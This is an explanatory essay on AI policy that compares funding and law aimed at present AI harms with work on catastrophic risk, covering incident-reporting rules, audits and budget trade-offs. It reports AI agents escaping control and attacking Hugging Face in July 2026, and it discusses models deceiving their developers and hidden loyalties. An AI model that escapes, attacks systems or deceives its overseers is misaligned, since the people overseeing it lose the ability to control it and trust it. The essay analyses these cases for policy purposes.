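Spending on catastrophic AI risks takes money from work on present AI harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work. A difference in funding between the two doesn't show that they would have. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, and without AI safety it might have given the $400 million to global health, which would not have helped people contest biased loan decisions.

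Grunewald found no sign that groups working on present harms were losing their donors in 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. But the 2023 grant came only months after the publicity about extinction risk from AI, and foundations can take longer than that to change their plans. The figures are also too old to show what happened as AI safety budgets grew.

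Staff numbers raise similar problems. By a rough estimate, AI safety organisations had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. But the estimate includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which Grunewald counts among the groups focused on present harms. Even an accurate total wouldn't show what these people would otherwise be doing. An engineer who joins an AI safety group might instead have worked on detecting deepfakes or joined a company building the next model.

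The critics have a better argument about influence than about money. Blake Richards and three co-authors pointed out in a 2023 essay in *Noema* that people take cues from one another about what to worry about. If the best-known scientists in a field talk about extinction, ambitious students may follow them, and the change would not appear in any budget. This is plausible, but people who came to AI because they worried about extinction could also become interested in its other harms.

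### What laws and policies cover

Critics also say that the debate about extinction helps AI companies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more say over policy, moves debate towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for it.
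2. If it does these things, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today.
3. It therefore distracts from present harms.

They dispute both premises. ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the alarm, and tobacco and energy executives had considerable political influence without anyone predicting extinction. Even if talk of existential risk had these effects, lawmakers can deal with more than one problem. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

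That example has dated, because Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, in September 2025. It was also evidence only about one politician. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, three of the four discussions about risks concerned subjects related to existential risk, which Grunewald accepts as some evidence of crowding out. On the other hand, President Biden's executive order of the same year, since revoked, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. (One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

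A broader analysis, by MIT, used a language model to rate how well each of about 1,000 AI laws, bills and policies covered each subdomain of the MIT taxonomy. The documents came from AGORA, a collection kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
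| Governance failure | Harm from AI systems interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralization |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Neither column includes AI systems pursuing their own goals, the usual subject of extinction scenarios. Apart from governance failure, the most widely covered subjects are problems that people already have with AI systems. If any subject gets too little attention in these documents, it is the society-wide risks in the right-hand column.

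Governance failure's high ranking is probably misleading. MIT warns that the model tended to mark documents as covering a risk whenever they used governance language, which almost any law does. A bill that sets up an AI office might count as covering governance failure even if it did not address why earlier oversight had failed.

Most of the documents are also proposals from the American government, usually at the federal level, so they are a poor guide to other countries or to the law in force. Older laws that may never mention AI also cover market power, pollution and employment. For example, a competition authority could block a merger between two AI companies without relying on any document in AGORA. The low ranking of power centralization shows that people who write AI policies seldom discuss it, but governments may still be able to deal with it through other laws.

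### What companies must report

Incident-reporting laws affect what future databases will contain. The table compares the definitions of an incident in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, as Sidhu and colleagues describe them. A model's "weights" are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

| | EU AI Act: "serious incident" | SB 53: "critical safety incident" |
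|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk |
| Events without harm | None | A model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
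| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

The EU's definition is closer to the everyday harms in incident databases, while SB 53's is closer to the catastrophes in researchers' forecasts. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the damage must come from a single incident.

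Neither law is likely to capture much diffuse harm. SB 53 wouldn't apply to the insurer that overcharged a million customers by $4 a month, because the law covers only developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models and the loss is far below $1 billion. Under the EU's definition, the overcharging could count if it discriminated against a protected group. Otherwise it would count only if many small losses can add up to "serious harm to property", and the definition doesn't settle whether they can.

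Recruitment software that discriminates could also count as a breach of fundamental rights, but somebody has to notice the discrimination first, and rejected applicants rarely can. Automatic monitoring can't fully replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitoring, reported 38% of incidents. Companies would have nothing to report under either law if power became concentrated through lawful contracts.

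SB 53 also didn't cover an event much closer to its purpose, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so the attack didn't qualify as a loss of control under the law. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts that the law didn't cover either. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

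According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These may give officials some warning, but the companies make the assessments themselves. A law aimed at preventing catastrophes should also require companies to report events in which an agent escapes without hurting anyone.

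### How much evidence should come first

Weak reporting makes it harder to decide how much evidence a government should have before it regulates. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that AI policy should rest on evidence and that governments should help produce it. They favour testing models before release, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

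*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Governor Newsom, counts simulations, technical analysis and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as harm that people have already observed. The report does not suggest that a government should wait for victims. For example, people can know what a nuclear weapon would do to a city without seeing one explode there.

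Some use calls for evidence-based AI policy to argue for delay. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, published an essay called "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell compare such demands for evidence with those of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which called for more research to put off regulation. They agree that evidence is essential, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks.

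Risks that are hard to measure or have no precedent are the most likely to be neglected. If a government won't require companies to disclose anything until someone has proved that their systems do harm, the proof may never appear. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI rules to produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to document their systems, report incidents and give independent auditors access.

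The comparison with tobacco is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that the AI companies' critics are right. By the mid-1960s, scientists had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. No comparable evidence supports the claim that AI will concentrate political power, and someone can ask for better evidence without acting for an industry.

The two groups of researchers mostly agree on the first steps. They would probably disagree more about expensive or restrictive rules, where it matters whether a government accepts an expert's forecast as sufficient evidence. A general demand for "evidence-based policy" doesn't establish how much evidence such rules need.

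### Where the next dollar should go

Someone with a limited budget may have to choose even if the two kinds of work don't usually compete. Suppose that AI-assisted fraud costs a country $100 million a year, and that there is also a 0.5% chance each year of an AI catastrophe costing $100 billion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is

0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million a year,

or five times the cost of fraud. It would be natural to conclude that a research agency should spend its money on the catastrophe. But suppose its next $1 million could either reduce fraud by 10% or reduce the chance of the catastrophe by 1%, from 0.5% to 0.495%. The work on fraud would save $10 million a year and the work on the catastrophe an expected $5 million, so fraud is the better choice, although it is the smaller problem. The research on the catastrophe would have to reduce its chance by 2% to do as well.

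The answer may change for the second $1 million. The agency will probably fund the most promising fraud research first, and the next fraud project might save only another $3 million. The agency should then spend the second $1 million on work to prevent the catastrophe, for a total expected saving of $15 million instead of $13 million. A sensible agency could therefore fund both without considering them equally important.

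This calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If the chance of the catastrophe were 5% a year, the same 1% reduction would be worth $50 million. At 0.05%, it would be worth only $500,000. The agency could check its work on fraud against the banks' losses the following year, but it could not confirm from any record that a risk had fallen from 0.5% to 0.495%. It might reasonably prefer results it can verify, though an agency that always did so would never spend anything on rare disasters.

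Expected dollar losses also don't capture everything people care about. A $100 billion loss that closed hospitals might do more damage than the same amount lost to small frauds over many years, and a pensioner who loses her savings suffers more than a bank that loses the same sum. An agency could give such losses more weight, but it would still need to estimate how much its spending would reduce them.

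### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures avoid much of the conflict because they help with both present and larger harms. Incident reporting is the clearest example, if it covers near misses. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for AI. One company might tell a reporting office that a new voice-cloning method was getting past banks' checks, and that report might prevent frauds the same week. Another might tell the same office that an agent had broken out of a test, which might lead other developers to fix the same weakness before a more capable agent found it.

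Independent audits work similarly. An auditor looking for bias in a system that allocates hospital beds would run different tests from one looking for hidden loyalties in a military system, but both need access to the system, records of how its developer trained it, and legal protection if the developer dislikes the results. A law that provides these supports both kinds of audit. Whistleblower protection, which SB 53 includes, can also help an employee expose a concealed present harm or a dangerous experiment.

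Auditors again have to choose between risks when they decide what to test. If an office can do 20 audits a year, each audit of a frontier model leaves one fewer for software that decides who gets a loan. Reports and audits also do little about harms that no single company can see, such as a small fall in hiring across an economy. To detect those, governments need employment statistics that record where employers use AI. Economists could also use these statistics to study the jobs people are losing now and any larger change that follows.
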